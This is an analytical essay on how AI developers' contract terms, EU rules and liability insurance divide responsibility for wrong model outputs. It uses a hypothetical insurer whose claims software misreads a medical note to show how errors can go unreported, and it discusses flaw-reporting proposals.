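| Who bears the loss from a wrong output? | The customer. OpenAI's liability is normally limited to 12 months' payments | The customer. Anthropic's liability is normally limited to 12 months' fees | The agency. The limit is what the reseller paid Anthropic for its use over 12 months | Set by Google's other cloud terms |
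| What is confidential? | Each party's confidential information. Neither may speak publicly about the relationship without permission | Each party's confidential information, including the customer's prompts and outputs | The same, subject to freedom-of-information law | The customer may not disclose outputs to third parties |
| What testing is restricted? | Reverse engineering and bypassing safety measures | Reverse engineering and building competing products | Reverse engineering and building competing products | Testing is allowed, but not commercial use |

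### Who pays for a wrong answer

Anthropic provides outputs "as is" and doesn't warrant that they are accurate or complete. Its customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They must also warn their own users to check factual statements. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. Buying through another company doesn't shift this responsibility to the developer. OpenAI's terms for a US government reseller contain the same clause, and the terms Anthropic (2024) set for Amazon Bedrock customers also left the evaluation of outputs to the customer.

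Both developers promise to defend customers against some lawsuits, but only those about intellectual property. A developer may have to pay if an output copies somebody's protected text, but it has not promised to defend a customer over an output that misstates a claimant's medical history. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, also make users responsible for overseeing its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

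Even if a customer could show that the developer had broken the contract, the compensation might be small. The hypothetical insurer's claims pipeline uses 800 million tokens a month, which costs $9,600 a year at an assumed average price of $1 per million. The insurer could normally recover no more than that, or eight cents for each of the year's 120,000 claims. The terms also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

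This division is arguably reasonable. The insurer knows what the output is for and can check it against the doctor's note, whereas a developer that earns a few cents from a claim can't take on the risk of the whole decision. The division also gives the insurer a strong reason to look for errors. But the insurer is unlikely to be compensated if it reports one, and the developer won't learn of errors through demands for payment.

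### What an integrator passes on

An integrator's customers usually have no contract with the model's developer. Under a 2025 enterprise agreement from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, customers may build its model into their own products, but this creates no direct contract between xAI and the products' users. The integrator remains responsible to xAI for those users.

Some integrators copy the developer's warnings into their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the buyer to Anthropic's commercial terms and repeats the warning that outputs may be false or incomplete. The software company IPsoft tells customers that it hasn't tested or verified the outputs of its AI features and that they should check them themselves. Customers must also accept the terms of the third parties that supply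 those features.

These clauses pass the duty to check from the developer to the integrator and then to the deployer, but they don't provide a way to send information back. If OpenAI has to announce that it is reducing functionality, it writes to the account holder. When an insurer uses a model through claims software, the account holder is the software company, and only its contract with the insurer could require it to forward the message.

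Contracts can also pass liability from the model's developer to its customers. If a third party sues OpenAI over a customer's application or content, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. If a claimant sued OpenAI because the claims software had misread a medical record, the integrator would normally have to pay for OpenAI's defence. It might then try to recover the money from the insurer, depending on their contract. An integrator that documents a recurring error therefore risks creating evidence against itself.

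### If everyone keeps to the contract

Suppose the insurer buys its claims software from an integrator that uses OpenAI's model, and the model makes the error about the healed back. The insurer has to evaluate the output, and the contracts may oblige it to involve a person. Davidson and colleagues report that OpenAI's rules require human review of high-stakes automated decisions, including those about insurance. Anthropic has a similar rule and also requires disclosure to the people affected. But in its August 2025 usage policy update, Anthropic limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, so they might not cover a field that only a scoring program reads.

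A reviewer will probably see the error if they open the doctor's note, but may approve the proposed offer if they look only at it and the score. The insurer could still say that a person had reviewed the decision. If the reviewer notices the error, the insurer can correct the claim and, under terms like those in the table, has no duty to tell the integrator. If the integrator hears of the error, it doesn't have to tell OpenAI. The claimant learns of it only if the insurer explains the correction or some other law requires an explanation.

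The insurer may be free to publish an example of the failure after removing the claimant's details, because a customer owns its outputs and the confidentiality clause in Anthropic's terms stops only Anthropic from disclosing the customer's content. A direct customer of OpenAI would have to be more careful, because the ban on public statements about the relationship could make it risky to name the model's supplier. An insurer that buys through an integrator would also have to check the integrator's terms.

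If OpenAI discovers the error itself three months after an update, it can correct the model without telling anyone, unless it decides that the update materially reduced functionality. New claims would then be assessed correctly, but the insurer wouldn't know to reopen the old ones, which could leave earlier claimants with low offers. A notice giving the affected model version and dates would let the insurer find the files to review.

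All the parties could therefore honour their contracts even if only one reviewer at the insurer, or a few engineers at OpenAI, knew of the error. Companies often tell each other more than their contracts require, because suppliers want to keep their customers and customers want their software fixed.

### What EU law puts into contracts

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies AI, tools or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider has to monitor its system and investigate serious incidents, so it has a good argument that the agreement should include notice of known faults. However, the article doesn't list such notice. It allows the AI Office to recommend template contract terms, but these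 are voluntary.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 25 and the deployers' duties until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk purposes listed in the Act. The insurance uses on that list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a pipeline that processes workers' compensation claims would probably not be high-risk. In that case, its supplier would owe nothing under Article 25(4).

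Article 53(1)(b) applies more widely because it doesn't depend on whether the finished system is high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and information about its training data, but not a list of known errors. If a developer learned that its model regularly misread healed injuries, an integrator could argue that the documentation should list this as a limitation. The developer might answer that the duty covers general limitations, not each fault it discovers. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

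Developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to answering an integrator's request for additional information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. This helps an integrator that already suspects a problem and knows what to ask.

Financial firms in the EU have stronger rights under DORA, the law on their computer systems. Article 30 requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include help when an incident occurs. When the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. An insurer could make this reporting duty cover accuracy by including accuracy on a fixed set of test claims among the service levels. If the contract promises only 99.9% availability,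 the supplier could argue that it has met the contract even when the software gives wrong answers.

Public authorities can use model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the high-risk version, a supplier that has reason to believe its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the public body. The buyer can also audit the supplier. A city's benefits office that used these clauses would be entitled to notice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't offer.

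The model clauses are voluntary, however, and cover only AI-specific matters, so the buyer still needs a main contract for payment and liability. They also bind only the supplier that signs them. An integrator can't promise to pass on faults that only the developer knows about unless the developer makes it a similar promise. A small integrator that accepts a developer's standard terms online has little power to get one.

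### Protection for outside testers

Contracts also affect what outsiders can find out. Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's terms prohibit a customer from checking whether answers are correct, so the insurer may run old claims through its pipeline. The restrictions matter more for people who study a model's weaknesses. Testing whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed may violate OpenAI's ban on bypassing protective measures, and a developer could argue that trying to identify a hidden model is reverse engineering.

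Davidson and colleagues found similar uncertainty in other fields. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses, so some psychologists and security researchers may not know whether their projects are allowed. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the terms could complicate benchmarking by companies that are developing their own models. They read the terms as of November 2025 and didn't interview researchers, so their study identifies unclear rules but doesn't measure how often developers enforce them or how much research the rules prevent.

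*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more complete remedy. Testers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the model and version, describes how to reproduce the problem and states which policy or expectation it violates. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and would promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules (a legal safe harbour). Because the same flaw can affect several companies' models and products, a shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need it.

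The hypothetical insurer could use such a report without revealing anyone's medical history. An employee could invent a doctor's note with the same wording about a healed injury, run it 50 times, and report that the model got it wrong 14 times. The centre could send the report to the developer, the cloud platforms and the integrators it knew of. It wouldn't know every company that used the model, but the developer and the platforms could forward the warning to their account holders. One insurer's warning could then reach another insurer that it has no contract with.

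Wider disclosure is a security risk when the flaw is a way to make a model help with an attack, because a report sent to 50 companies could leak before the developer has fixed the problem. Software security teams usually give the supplier time to fix a flaw before they tell a wider group. Errors like the misread injury are much less useful to attackers, so there is less reason to delay a warning about them. A safe harbour might also give an attacker an excuse, so Longpre and colleagues want it to protect only testers who follow the rules.

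Reading and reproducing reports also takes staff time, and many reports may be poor. The volunteer maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of bad submissions, many written with AI. With language models, a single wrong answer also shows little about how often the model fails. A standard form with fields for the number of attempts and failures would filter out some weak reports, and a developer could automatically rerun the prompts from the remaining reports before anyone read them.

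Adoption has been limited so far. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers, so an invented fact or misread note didn't qualify. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbour that its clients can adopt for good-faith AI research. It addresses the legal risk of testing those clients' systems but doesn't distribute testers' findings to everyone affected. That month, Davidson and colleagues were still calling for a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms.

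### What liability insurers could learn

Liability insurance is one common type of contract that does require companies to report their mistakes. The insured business must usually tell its insurer promptly when someone makes a claim against it, and many policies also let it report problems that might lead to a claim. If a hospital's summary tool omits an allergy and the patient sues, the hospital's insurer will hear about the case even if the tool's developer never does.

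New exclusions could close off part of this route. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The widest version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. A toy company whose policy contained this version might have no cover if its talking bear told a child how to light a match and the child was burned. The insurance group W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions.

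Insurers are cautious partly because many customers depend on the same model, as when one model makes 100 insurers misread healed injuries in the same month. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

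A liability insurer with many clients could see a pattern that each client would miss. Suppose 100 companies use the same claims software and each settles one dispute a year about a misread old injury. Each company sees an isolated complaint, but an insurer that covered all 100 would have 100 similar files, including settlements that never reached a court or newspaper.

Medicine offers a precedent. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Its reviewers found that breathing problems caused a large share of the most serious injuries and that better monitoring could have prevented many of them. As with other collections of known cases, the reviewers couldn't calculate an injury rate from the files, but they could identify a common cause.

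AI claims would be harder to study in this way. The anaesthetist's patient knew that something had gone wrong, whereas someone who accepts a low offer may never make a claim over it. Whoever writes the file may blame a careless adjuster without mentioning any software. And if a policy excludes AI, the company has less reason to send its insurer the details. Liability insurers could collect better evidence by asking, for every claim, whether a model was involved and, if so, which version it was and who supplied it.

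Specialised AI insurance could supply some of the missing measurements. Armilla, which began selling such cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it. Its policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls well below the level first measured. To settle a claim, the insurer needs to know how often the model was right before and after the decline, which is more than any public incident register contains. But insurers use these measurements to set prices, so they have a reason to keep them from competitors. A regulator could ask insurers for combined figures on each widely used model without requiring clients' names.
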